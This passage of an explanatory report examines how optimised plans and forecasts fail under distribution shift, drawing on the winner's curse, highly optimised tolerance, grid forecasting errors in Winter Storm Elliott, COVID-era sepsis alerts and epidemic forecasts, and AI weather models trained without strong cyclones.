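Enough data would remove an overestimate caused only by random noise, but Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) proved in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that a large overestimate can remain even with unlimited data. A power line can illustrate the abstract example in their proof. Useful power rises in proportion to the load, reaching 100 units at 99% of the maximum load. It then falls steeply, reaching zero at full load because the line trips.

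An analyst has unlimited data, spread evenly over all loads, and fits a straight line through zero. The fitted line predicts 99.5 units at full load and explains about 96% of the variation in the data. An optimiser that maximises predicted output therefore chooses full load, where actual output is zero. The model was wrong mainly in 1% of its range, but the optimiser placed every future case there. The plan itself moved the deployment distribution Q away from the historical distribution P, although nothing outside the utility had changed.

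Flexible models such as random forests could represent the sudden drop, but analysts usually constrain them to stop them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues explain that this constraint, called regularisation, pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. A model may therefore show a rarely tried option as nearly harmless when it does serious harm. Checking the plan with a separate model trained on separate data does not solve the problem, because both models can be wrong in the same direction.

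To see how large the effect could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that matches refugees to cities to raise employment. They constructed the data so that no matching could do better than random assignment. A published method still yielded estimated gains of about 60%, while earlier studies using such methods had estimated gains of 22–75% for real refugees. The simulation does not show that the real gains were zero. After seeing the critique, the team behind one of the earlier studies developed new estimates that did not depend on a predictive model.

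Such estimates use past cases in which the actual decision matched the one the new plan would have made, and they work best if the past decisions were made at random. Some social programmes can randomise their decisions, but disaster planners don't decide at random where to build flood walls, so they have to rely more heavily on models.

Bastani and colleagues also looked at 55 papers published in the journal *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the researchers evaluated the decision with a method open to the curse, and in 35 they used the same model that had produced the decision. Sixteen of the 53 papers dealt with healthcare. The sample covers only one journal and is weak evidence of how often grid operators or hospitals make the same mistake, but it shows that expert reviewers regularly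 let it through.

### Preparing for the likely hazards

Planners usually have to divide a limited budget between several hazards, and the past record affects how they divide it. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle developed a theory of the result, called highly optimised tolerance. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes systems that perform well and withstand the disturbances their designers expected, but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

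Doyle and Carlson (2000) express this as a formula in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*. Hazard i has probability pᵢ and receives a share rᵢ of the resources. If it strikes, it causes a loss f(rᵢ), which falls as the share rises. The planner chooses the shares, which must sum to 1, to minimise the expected loss, Σ pᵢ f(rᵢ).

In the simplest version, f(r) = −ln r, so a hazard that receives all the resources causes no loss, and the loss grows without limit as the share approaches zero. Moving a little money to hazard i reduces the expected loss at a rate of pᵢ/rᵢ. If this rate were higher for one hazard than for another, the planner could reduce the total expected loss by moving money to the hazard with the higher rate. At the best split all the rates are equal, so each hazard's share equals its probability. Data compression follows the same rule, giving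 short codes to common symbols and long codes to rare ones.

For example, an emergency service's next major call might have a 90% chance of being a windstorm, a 9% chance of being a flood and a 1% chance of being a heatwave.

| Hazard | Original probability | Share of resources | Loss if it strikes | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windstorm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Flood | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
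| Heatwave | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.40 |

The expected loss is 0.36. If the service had split its resources equally, every hazard would cause a loss of 1.10, so optimisation cuts the expected loss by two-thirds. After the shift, the optimised split has an expected loss of 2.60, while the equal split still has a loss of 1.10. Even the best split for the new probabilities would have an expected loss of 1.09.

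If heatwaves become twice as likely, at 2%, and windstorms correspondingly less likely, the optimised split's expected loss rises only from 0.36 to 0.40. The equal split becomes better only when the probability of a heatwave exceeds 17%. In this example, small errors in the probabilities matter little, but a large error about a neglected hazard greatly increases the expected loss. Doyle and Carlson warn that using wrong probabilities can misallocate resources "sometimes with disastrous effects", particularly for rare hazards.

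For forest fires, Doyle and Carlson use a loss that rises more steeply than the logarithm as resources shrink. It can be written as f(r) = ½(1/r² − 1), and shares are then proportional to the cube root of each probability. With the original probabilities above, windstorms would receive 59% of the resources, floods 28% and heatwaves 13%. Although this split is much more even than 90–9–1, the shift raises the expected loss from 1.7 to 13.3, while an equal split keeps it at 4.0. A plan's fragility therefore depends on how quickly losses grow when protection is thin, as well as on the shares.

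### The forest-fire model

Carlson and Doyle illustrate the theory with an imaginary forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each square contains a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on one square, and the designer knows how likely it is to land on each, for instance from "the past history of events". If the spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of squares that still have a tree after the fire.

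If someone plants trees at random on a large grid, the yield first rises with the number of trees. Once trees cover about 59% of the grid, many of them join into one connected cluster, and a single spark can destroy much of the forest. Planting more trees then reduces the yield.

A designer can do much better by adding trees one at a time, always in the square that raises the expected yield most. Carlson and Doyle achieved yields above 0.9 this way. The method produces compact patches of trees separated by lines of empty squares that act as firebreaks. The patches are small where sparks are common and large where sparks are rare, because firebreaks take up space that could hold trees. In a follow-up paper, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), Carlson and Doyle found that even a small amount of design has a marked effect on the forest.

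One misplaced tree in a firebreak can let a fire spread from one patch to the next. A change in where sparks land can do more damage. The designer left the largest patches undivided because sparks were rare there. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, a patch's chance of catching fire becomes proportional to its size, so these patches burn most often. Such a change doesn't affect a randomly planted forest, because its layout never depended on the spark probabilities, but that forest has larger fires on average to begin with.

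Carlson and Doyle wrote that the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Real forests also have slopes, wind, dry seasons and fuel that builds up when people suppress fires.

### Do the sizes of real disasters support the theory?

Much of the evidence for highly optimised tolerance comes from power laws. In a power law, the share of events larger than size s is proportional to s^−α, so very large events are much more common than under a bell curve. If α = ½, making the size threshold 100 times larger reduces the share of events above it to a tenth. Optimising the imaginary forest produces a power law even when the spark probabilities follow a bell curve, because the designer allows large patches where fires are unlikely.

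Doyle and Carlson compared the theory with 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995. Their formula predicts α = ½ for a two-dimensional forest, and the data matched it closely. The main rival theory at the time was self-organised criticality, in which simple processes such as tree growth and lightning bring a system to a critical point without any design. A standard forest-fire model of that kind did not fit the data. It gives α = 0.15, so fires 100 times as large would still be half as common.

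But the prediction of ½ depends on how the theorist sets up the model. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the forest model and obtained α = 1½, far from the value for real fires. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, traced the difference to the number of firebreaks, which are numerous and close together in the continuous version but scarce in the version with α = ½. This reconciles the two calculations, but the match with real fires is less impressive if the theory can produce either slope.

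Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that historical fires in places without human intervention, and so without firebreaks, had much the same size distribution as recent fires. They suggest that rivers, bare ground and other natural barriers may act like firebreaks. If so, the size distribution cannot show whether deliberate optimisation made a forest fragile.

Later studies have not settled the cause. *The emergence of scale-free fires in Australia* explains the pattern there by a percolation transition, the point at which separate patches of vegetation join up. This explanation does not require a designer. *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019* fitted five distributions with many large events to California's fires, and all five captured the main pattern. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) points out that optimisation can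 also produce distributions other than a power law, depending on the goal and the constraints. A power law is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of optimisation.

Real systems may also fall well short of an optimum. Doyle and Carlson concede that no one had optimised all the forests in their data as a whole, but argue that the theory can still fit if different forests depart from the optimum in unrelated ways. That condition may not hold where decision-makers affect one another. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the single designer with many self-interested players. This is closer to a grid with many owners, where one company can save money by cutting its reserves while its neighbours bear part of the risk.

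These objections make it hard to say how much of the damage in real disasters is due to optimisation. However, the three-hazard calculation does not depend on power laws, which Carlson and Doyle themselves consider the least important feature of their theory. The calculation requires only that someone divided scarce resources according to estimated probabilities and that the probabilities then changed. To find out whether this happened in a particular grid or hospital, researchers would have to examine its plans and budgets, because a graph of disaster sizes does not contain that information.

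### Whether fragility is unavoidable

Newman and colleagues raised a more practical objection, that the designer in the forest model has the wrong goal. Maximising the average yield treats one fire that destroys 100 trees as equal to 100 fires that destroy one tree each, but most people would consider the single large fire worse. They therefore gave large losses extra weight, using the function u(s) = (1 − s)^α/α, where s is the share of the forest lost and α measures the designer's attitude to risk (this α is unrelated to the slope of a power law). At α = 1 the designer cares only about the average, and lower values represent a stronger dislike of large losses.

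On a 128-by-128 grid, maximising the average gave a yield of 0.904, compared with 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5. The cautious designs eliminated fires that destroy the entire forest while lowering the yield by less than two percentage points. Newman and colleagues conjectured that the smaller patches would also limit the damage from gaps in firebreaks and changes in spark patterns. They noted that the loss from caution could be much larger in other models.

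In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that networks with linear dynamics, in which doubling a disturbance doubles the response, cannot be both as efficient as possible and as robust as possible to changes in their own connections. Alderson (2019), in *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise*, presents a broader conjecture that any complex system made robust in some respects will remain fragile in others.

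Caution sacrifices little yield in Newman and colleagues' forest, which is compatible with that conjecture. Alderson points out that robustness has a clear meaning only for a stated property and set of disturbances. The cautious forest is robust to large fires from a single spark. It might still do badly if ten sparks landed at once or a disease killed the trees, and protecting it against those would reduce yield further. A designer can often protect a system against a known type of failure with little sacrifice, but fixed resources don't allow protection against every type.

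### What optimisation saves

An unoptimised system is not necessarily safer. A densely planted random forest burns badly wherever the spark lands, and Carlson and Doyle note that a truly random road system, without lanes or traffic laws, would jam with very few cars. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response*, a study of wildfire suppression, says that highly optimised systems use resources far more efficiently than self-organised critical ones. In the three-hazard example, the equal split has three times the expected loss of the optimised split as long as the original probabilities hold.

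In the capacity example, the best capacity for turbulent demand, which averages 108 with a standard deviation of 10, is 124.5 units. A utility that built this much from the start would spend 14 more than one with 108.2 units in every ordinary year and 57 less in every turbulent year. The smaller capacity is therefore cheaper in the long run unless more than about one year in five is turbulent. An intermediate capacity may be better than either, depending on the value of slack, which is capacity beyond what expected conditions need.

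If one year in ten is turbulent, the smaller capacity saves 127 over nine ordinary years and costs an extra 57 in the tenth. The savings exceed the extra cost, but different people may receive the savings and bear the cost. Every customer pays a slightly lower bill for nine years, but only some households lose power in the tenth, and some of those may depend on it for heating or medical equipment.

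## How have forecasts held up in grids and hospitals during real crises?

Forecasts have often been much less accurate in crises than on ordinary days, and many organisations have erred in the same direction at once. But some of the harm came from untested software, frozen power stations and models that were already poor before the crisis. Winter Storm Elliott, which brought sudden cold to most of the eastern United States in late December 2022, is unusually well documented.

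### Demand forecasts in Winter Storm Elliott

On 14 December 2022 the National Weather Service warned of a high risk of temperatures far below normal across much of the United States from 22 to 25 December, but grid operators still underestimated how much electricity people would use. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint investigation by the federal regulator, FERC, and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid, NERC, covers eight operators in the worst-hit area. Each forecast its peak demand for 23 and 24 December four, three, two and one days ahead, and only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many operators aim for about 3%.

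The 64 forecasts all concern one storm on one holiday weekend, so they are much weaker evidence than 64 separate tests would be. The investigation also concentrated on operators in trouble. Results varied more across the wider region, where ERCOT runs the grid in most of Texas, SPP in the central plains, and MISO in much of the Midwest and part of the South. Most of the figures below come from S&P Global (2023), and errors are given as shares of actual demand.

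| Operator and day | Day-ahead forecast and actual peak | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|
| PJM, 23 December | 127,000 MW forecast, 136,010 MW actual | 6.6% |
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 MW forecast, 73,658 MW actual | 8.0% |
| ERCOT, 23 December | Record winter peak of 73,910 MW | 4% |
| SPP, 22 December | Record winter peak of 47,157 MW | 9% |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 MW forecast, 105,916 MW actual | 5.6% |
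| ISO New England, 24 December | Peak very close to the forecast | Almost nothing |

Published figures differ on how far PJM's forecast fell below peak demand during Winter Storm Elliott. A PJM spokesperson told S&P Global that demand had peaked at about 140,500 MW, 8% above the forecast of 127,000 MW, but the difference is nearly 10% of the peak. FERC and NERC give the same forecast, but for the actual peak they use what demand would have been if operators had not paid or asked customers to cut back. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives that peak as 136,010 MW, so the forecast was 9,010 MW too low, which is 6.6% of the peak or 7.1% of the forecast.

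The error also depends on when PJM made the forecast. *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'* (Willson, 2023), published by E&E News, reports that the first forecast for 23 December, made days ahead, was 14% too low. *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023) traces the later forecasts, using a slightly different estimate of the peak. The forecast was 9.3% too low early on 22 December and 7.6% too low by noon, then hardly changed for the next day. At 5.45 p.m. on 23 December, the forecast for the 6 p.m. hour was still more than 4% too low.

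PJM's staff had already raised the forecast for 23 December by hand, from 124,600 to 127,000 MW. On the morning of the 23rd, demand was running below the forecast, and the forecasting team concluded that the holiday was reducing it and would do so on the 24th as well. This was partly why the forecast for the 24th was wrong. The cold front was still crossing PJM's territory, and demand climbed all day. That evening, the forecast for 8 a.m. on 24 December was still 8.3% too low, and the error fell to 3.7% only shortly before midnight. By 5.45 a.m. the forecast was within 1.4%, but it was too late to prepare power stations that were slow to start. Another 1,700 MW or so of plant was out for maintenance, and PJM could recall it only with 72 hours' notice.

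PJM's average error for the month would have shown little of this. If a forecast is 2% off on 22 days and 6.6% off on the 23rd, the average error is 2.2%, which is within a 3% target. "What matters is not the mean but the misses," Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for both the Texas and the federal regulator, told S&P Global.

### Had the models never seen such conditions?

PJM explained its error by saying that the model "had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23", when a record fall in temperature coincided with a holiday and a weekend. The temperature dropped by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours in some areas. The previous PJM record was 22°F, set in 2014. MISO similarly said that no December day in its historical data came close to the temperatures expected for the 23rd. SPP lacked data on the effect of extreme wind chill, and thought its models' forecasts might also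 have been too low because snow and ice were predicted but never came.

Sotkiewicz, an economist, argued that there was a precedent. He pointed to 30 January 2014, a similarly cold day on which PJM's demand reached 136,437 MW, and urged forecasters to "forget about the calendar" and look at the weather. By his figures, demand during Elliott peaked at 136,199 MW, which was not among PJM's ten highest winter peaks. He also argued that there had been warning signs in other markets. At one gas trading point in PJM's area, the price for next-day delivery had risen almost eightfold between 21 and 22 December.

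Vincent Duane, a former senior vice president at PJM, disagreed, telling Willson that he did not think any historical data would have helped people forecast such a storm on a Saturday just before Christmas.

Both descriptions are partly right, because the models used much less history than PJM had. PJM trained them on three years of data, as did most of the operators in the federal investigation, so in December 2022 the data went back only to about December 2019. All ten of PJM's highest winter peaks were older than that, the latest from January 2019. The data also had no Saturday Christmas Eve, since the last one was in 2016. A longer history would have included very cold days and a Saturday Christmas Eve, but not the two together, nor such a rapid drop in temperature.

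Outdated data in a longer history can also make a model less accurate on ordinary days. One compromise is to use a short history for routine forecasts and search the whole archive when extreme weather is expected. PJM's staff did look at errors from the same holiday in previous years, but this may have made the forecast worse. Those earlier forecasts had tended to be too high, and PJM had changed its methods to correct for that. During Elliott, such a correction pushed the forecast in the wrong direction.

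An inaccurate weather forecast explains only part of the error. After the storm, some operators reran their models with the actual temperatures, a method engineers call backcasting. Their demand forecasts were still wrong, according to FERC and NERC. These backcasts are the nearest thing to a controlled test in the Elliott record, because they remove the error in the weather forecast and leave the other causes in place.

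Electric heating is a likely reason for the remaining error. Heat pumps draw warmth from the outside air, but below about 0°F (−18°C) homes that have them must rely on electric resistance heaters, which use far more power. At −10°F (−23°C), hourly demand can reach four times its level at freezing point. A model fitted to mild winters is based on few examples of this steep rise, just as the imaginary city's record in the earlier example stopped at 35°C. The speed of the temperature drop also mattered. Heaters in different houses normally switch on and off at different times, but they all run continuously when the temperature plunges.

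These explanations point to conditions that were missing from the training data more than to a change in how households respond to cold. PJM's staff checked national statistics on electric heating and found no switch to it in their area large enough to explain the error. The holiday effect is harder to classify. Most of the operators expected the holiday to reduce demand, but in the extreme cold it did not. That could be a lasting change in behaviour, but it could equally be how people have always behaved on very cold holidays, which are too rare for the models to have learned from.

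ISO New England, by contrast, forecast its peak accurately, which fits this account. Its spokesperson could not name a specific reason, but he noted that people there rely less on electricity for heating and that temperatures may have been closer to normal than elsewhere, so the software had more comparable days to draw on. ISO New England had more trouble outside the peak hours, when the arctic air moved further east than expected.

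### The software error in Texas

ERCOT's error had a cause unrelated to the weather. The company had upgraded its main forecasting software on 6 December, and the new version applied the usual holiday reduction in demand twice. According to ERCOT (2023), the resulting forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low, so its staff switched to two backup models from an outside vendor. These were less sophisticated than ERCOT's own, so their forecasts were also too low. The software's maker, Itron, denied that the software was at fault and said that ERCOT had not had a chance to test the new features thoroughly.

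Counting the holiday twice would have made ERCOT's forecasts too low even on a mild Christmas, so distribution shift does not explain the whole error. The storm did contribute, because the front reached the major cities several hours early and the temperature fell further than forecast. The backup models did not count the holiday twice, so their errors must have had other causes, such as the weather forecast or their own design.

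ERCOT's forecasts also show how much lead time matters. Five days ahead, ERCOT expected a peak of 47,961 MW on Christmas Day. A day ahead, it raised that to 58,262 MW. The actual peak was 60,870 MW, so both forecasts were too low, the first by 21% and the second by 4%.

Wind and solar forecasts held up better. ERCOT's average day-ahead error for wind was 5.07% during the storm, against 3.6% for all of December, and its solar forecasts were slightly more accurate than usual. Before the storm, ERCOT's meteorologists noticed that the normal forecasts might be too optimistic and switched to more cautious ones. The cautious wind forecast turned out too low, but the normal one would have been slightly too high at the evening peak on 22 December, when an overestimate would have been more dangerous.

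### How much harm did the forecasts do?

Large forecast errors did not always lead to emergencies. ERCOT's reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which it declares the first level of emergency. ISO New England forecast peak demand almost exactly but still had to declare an emergency on the evening of 24 December, because it had lost more than 2,000 MW of generation and more than 1,000 MW of imports from Quebec.

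Further south, six utilities had to cut off customers at different times, for a total of more than 5,400 MW. It was the largest deliberate cut in the history of the eastern grid. Two of them, LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper in South Carolina, had added a margin for error to their demand forecasts and had the smallest errors of the eight operators for 24 December. Both still ran short of power during the storm.

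The main reason was power station failures. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation that had been expected to run was unavailable across the eastern grid. In the PJM area, unavailable generation grew from about 13,400 MW at 5 a.m. on 23 December to 33,000 MW at 6 p.m. That increase of almost 20,000 MW was about twice the error in the demand forecast. By the next morning, about 47,000 MW was unavailable.

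PJM went into 23 December expecting to have 158,000 MW of capacity for a peak of 127,000 MW, a surplus of 31,000 MW. With a correct demand forecast, it would have expected a surplus of 22,000 MW. That might still have looked ample, but it would have given PJM more reason to call on slow-starting plants, about 3,000 MW of which it could not start in time. PJM's estimate from before the winter was more accurate than its forecast for the day. It had estimated that demand would reach 136,867 MW in a typical season, which is within 1% of the peak during Elliott.

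PJM's expectations of supply were further off. Based on recent history, it expected generator failures to increase by 5–10% in bitter cold, but more than 24% of its fleet was out of action by 8 a.m. on 24 December. It also assumed that freezing wells would cut Appalachian gas production by 2–3 billion cubic feet a day, as in earlier cold spells, but the loss was close to 10 billion. PJM had little or no notice of 92% of the generator failures.

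The outages were therefore partly a problem of relying on historical data. PJM based its estimate of supply on past experience, and that estimate failed more badly than the demand forecast did. The historical record contained a warning here too, since 22% of PJM's generation had been out of action in the cold of January 2014. PJM had since introduced checklists and penalties for plants that failed to deliver, so it had some reason to expect better. Before the storm, owners confirmed that they had completed the checklist or an equivalent for 1,313 of 1,402 generating units (about 94%).

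Plant owners' records were also unreliable. More than three-quarters of the units that failed because of freezing did so at temperatures above their owners' stated operating minimum. A plant's documented limit is a kind of forecast, and later modifications to the plant may have made it out of date.

The demand forecasts may have caused some of the outages. Travis Kavulla, a vice president at the power company NRG, told Willson that gas plant owners are less likely to buy fuel ahead of time when they hear that demand will be low. FERC and NERC confirm that many gas plants had not arranged fuel in advance and could not get any when operators called on them, but they do not estimate how many would have arranged it if the forecasts had been higher. Plant owners also have a financial interest in this explanation, because PJM estimated it would charge about $1.8 billion to those whose plants failed,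 according to the American Public Power Association.

Some shortages also made others worse. Pumped-storage plants use spare electricity at night to pump water uphill, then generate power from it during the day. On the night of 23 December, demand stayed so high and so many generators were out of action that PJM could not refill the reservoirs, which left it with very little of this power for the morning peak.

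The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies most of Tennessee and parts of the neighbouring states, had less spare capacity. Its plan for an extreme winter peak left it 1,284 MW short, and it expected to close the gap by getting customers to reduce demand by up to 1,626 MW. The plan allowed for 2,800 MW of unexpected outages, but on the morning of 23 December TVA had 6,500 MW of them. TVA also bought power from its neighbours, but the storm reached them within hours and they needed the power themselves. For the first time in its history, TVA ordered local utilities to cut off customers, and it did so again the next morning.

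This evidence doesn't show what would have happened with better forecasts, because no otherwise identical grid went through the same storm with them. Comparing operators helps a little, but Texas and New England differed from Tennessee in their weather, heating and reserves as well as their forecasts. Investigators also write far more about storms that cause blackouts than about storms that pass without trouble, so their reports can show how forecasts fail but will make failures seem more common than they are.

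### When demand falls, and when it keeps growing

The COVID-19 lockdowns of spring 2020 caused forecast errors in the other direction. Offices, shops and schools closed, and demand in New York and across the PJM area fell below what the same weather would have brought a few weeks earlier. Because of this change in the relationship between weather and demand, known as a concept shift, models fitted to earlier years tended to forecast too much demand. Researchers found the same for the French grid.

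Overestimating demand usually does less harm than underestimating it. An operator that expects too much demand pays to keep unnecessary plants ready. If it expects too little, it may not call on slow-starting plants in time, and then have to rely on more expensive ones or run short. Kavulla told S&P Global that operators typically overestimate demand for this reason, which makes the widespread underestimates during Elliott all the more unusual. The direction of an error can therefore matter as much as its size, since a forecast that is 5% too low in a cold spell can contribute to blackouts, while one that is 5% too high in a lockdown wastes money.

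Data centres cause forecast errors that build up more slowly. Suppose new data centres add 600 MW of constant demand to a grid each year, and a model weights the last three years equally and has no input for growth. Its forecasts will reflect average demand over those years, which is about 18 months out of date, so they will be about 900 MW too low. An operator can correct this by feeding recent demand into the model or adding the new load by hand. FERC and NERC report that a couple of operators mentioned demand growth in their areas when explaining their errors during Elliott. These operators stressed the need to know where the growth was and whether it came from homes, factories or data centres. This matters in a cold spell because a new housing estate with electric heating will use much more power than usual, while a data centre may not.

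### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Many American hospitals use software that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a patient's score passes a threshold. One widely used version, the Epic Sepsis Model, comes from the company that supplies the hospitals' electronic records. It calculates the score from data such as vital signs and laboratory results.

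*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2). The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in the spring of 2020 because nurses were receiving so many.

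There are two plausible reasons for the increase. Most of the patients who stayed away were healthy enough to wait for an operation, so those who remained were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised alerts per patient by 54% (1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54). But it could not have raised the total number of alerts, which must have grown because of patients still in hospital or newly arrived. Many of these patients had COVID-19, which causes fever and rapid breathing, as sepsis does.

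Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis. The study counted alerts without checking each one against a diagnosis, so it cannot show whether the model had become less accurate. It also had no comparison group of similar hospitals without COVID-19. It does show that the workload changed abruptly. A threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts in a normal month can produce too many to handle in an epidemic, even if the model ranks patients by risk as well as before.

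The model had serious weaknesses before the pandemic, so its failures in the spring of 2020 can't all be blamed on the epidemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan in 2018 and 2019. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. It ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

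Turning off the alerts was a reasonable response to overload, but it had a drawback that is hard to measure. Nurses who receive too many alerts may start to ignore them, including the correct ones. Without any alerts, staff have to notice every case themselves at a time when they have more seriously ill patients to watch. Whether patients at Michigan were better or worse off would depend on how many of the alerts had led to earlier treatment, which cannot be determined from the number of alerts.

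### Epidemic forecasts at turning points

Hospitals also need to know how many patients are coming. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups and combined them into an ensemble. The groups had to submit their forecasts before the outcomes were known, and evaluators compared them with a baseline that assumed recent numbers would stay the same. The Hub's record includes quiet weeks and successes, which makes it more trustworthy than a collection of reports on failures.

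In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022), Cramer, Ray and colleagues assessed 27 models that forecast deaths. Two-thirds were more accurate than a baseline that assumed nothing would change. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from individual models, was the most consistently accurate. Deaths are easier to forecast than infections, because people who will die in the next two weeks have often already tested positive.

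Case forecasts did worse, especially when the epidemic changed direction. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Each forecast included a range that should have contained the actual number of cases 95% of the time. As cases climbed in winter 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges contained it less than half the time. Most models still beat the baseline overall, and the ensembles did best.

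A simple example shows why turning points are hard to forecast. Suppose a hospital admits 100 COVID-19 patients a week and admissions are about to start doubling every week. A forecast of no change will be 300 patients too low after two weeks. Once the doubling is under way, a model that continues it will do well until the peak. If admissions then level off at 800 a week, the model's forecast for two weeks later will be 3,200, four times the actual number. Averaging many models reduces the effect of their individual errors, but it does not help much if they all continue the same trend.

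A forecast's range matters more than its central estimate to a hospital deciding how many beds to open, because the hospital has to plan for more than the expected number of patients. If the range is too narrow when cases are rising, the hospital will open too few beds even if it follows the forecast exactly.

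## Can AI weather models forecast events beyond their training record?

AI weather models can forecast some events that are unprecedented in a particular place. But when researchers removed every strong tropical cyclone from one model's training data, it could no longer forecast the strongest storms. Studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about record heat, cold and wind, partly because they judged the forecasts differently.

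### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how wind, pressure, temperature and moisture change from one moment to the next. The laws of physics are the same at 45°C as at 35°C, so the model has no built-in limit at the highest temperature on record. It has other weaknesses, such as a grid too coarse to represent single thunderstorms, whose effects modellers approximate with simpler formulas. Many meteorologists regard HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), as the leading forecast of this kind. ECMWF also produces IFS-ENS, an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions.

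Most AI weather models are neural networks that contain no equations of physics. Their training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the process for FourCastNet, an early example. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere at one time, x(t), and outputs an estimate of the state six hours later:

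x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Training adjusts them to bring the output as close as possible to the ERA5 data for six hours later, often by minimising the squared error. To forecast five days ahead, the trained network runs 20 times, with each run after the first starting from the previous output. One training run of FourCastNet took about a week on four graphics processors, but a trained AI model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one.

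AI models now usually have lower average errors than numerical models. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, report that GraphCast had lower errors than HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, and that the AI ensemble GenCast did better than IFS-ENS on 97.2% of 1,320. Each measure is an average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so extremes have little influence on it.

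Forecasters still need physics-based models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models depend on them for training data and, in most cases, for the starting conditions of each forecast.

Emergency services need to know how AI models behave in unprecedented weather before relying on them for warnings. If a forecast shows a devastating hurricane as a moderate one, a city has no reason to evacuate, and the forecast may contain no sign that it is wrong. Grid operators have a similar problem because they use weather forecasts to predict demand.

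### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on several versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. One version contained all the data, and another excluded every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the training data. To check whether a smaller training set would itself worsen performance, they made a third version by removing a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong storms. They trained the network five times on each version, from different random starting weights.

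They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. The networks trained on the full data and on the randomly reduced data forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the storms strengthened until they neared the 988 hPa limit, then almost stopped strengthening and barely got below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already below 988 hPa, the predicted storm weakened towards the strengths in the training data.

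Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how this could affect a warning. Its winds increased by 85 mph (140 km/h) in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from networks whose training data included strong storms reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Every forecast from networks trained without those storms showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, and none went below 980 hPa within five days.

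Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, because all three versions were about equally accurate for global weather and weaker cyclones. Even track forecasts for the Category 5 storms were about as good without strong cyclones in the training data, probably because cyclones are steered by large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The reduced training data still included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. They get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

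Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one hazard, because retraining is expensive. They speculate that other AI models have the same weakness, since those models learn in much the same way.

### Learning from other regions

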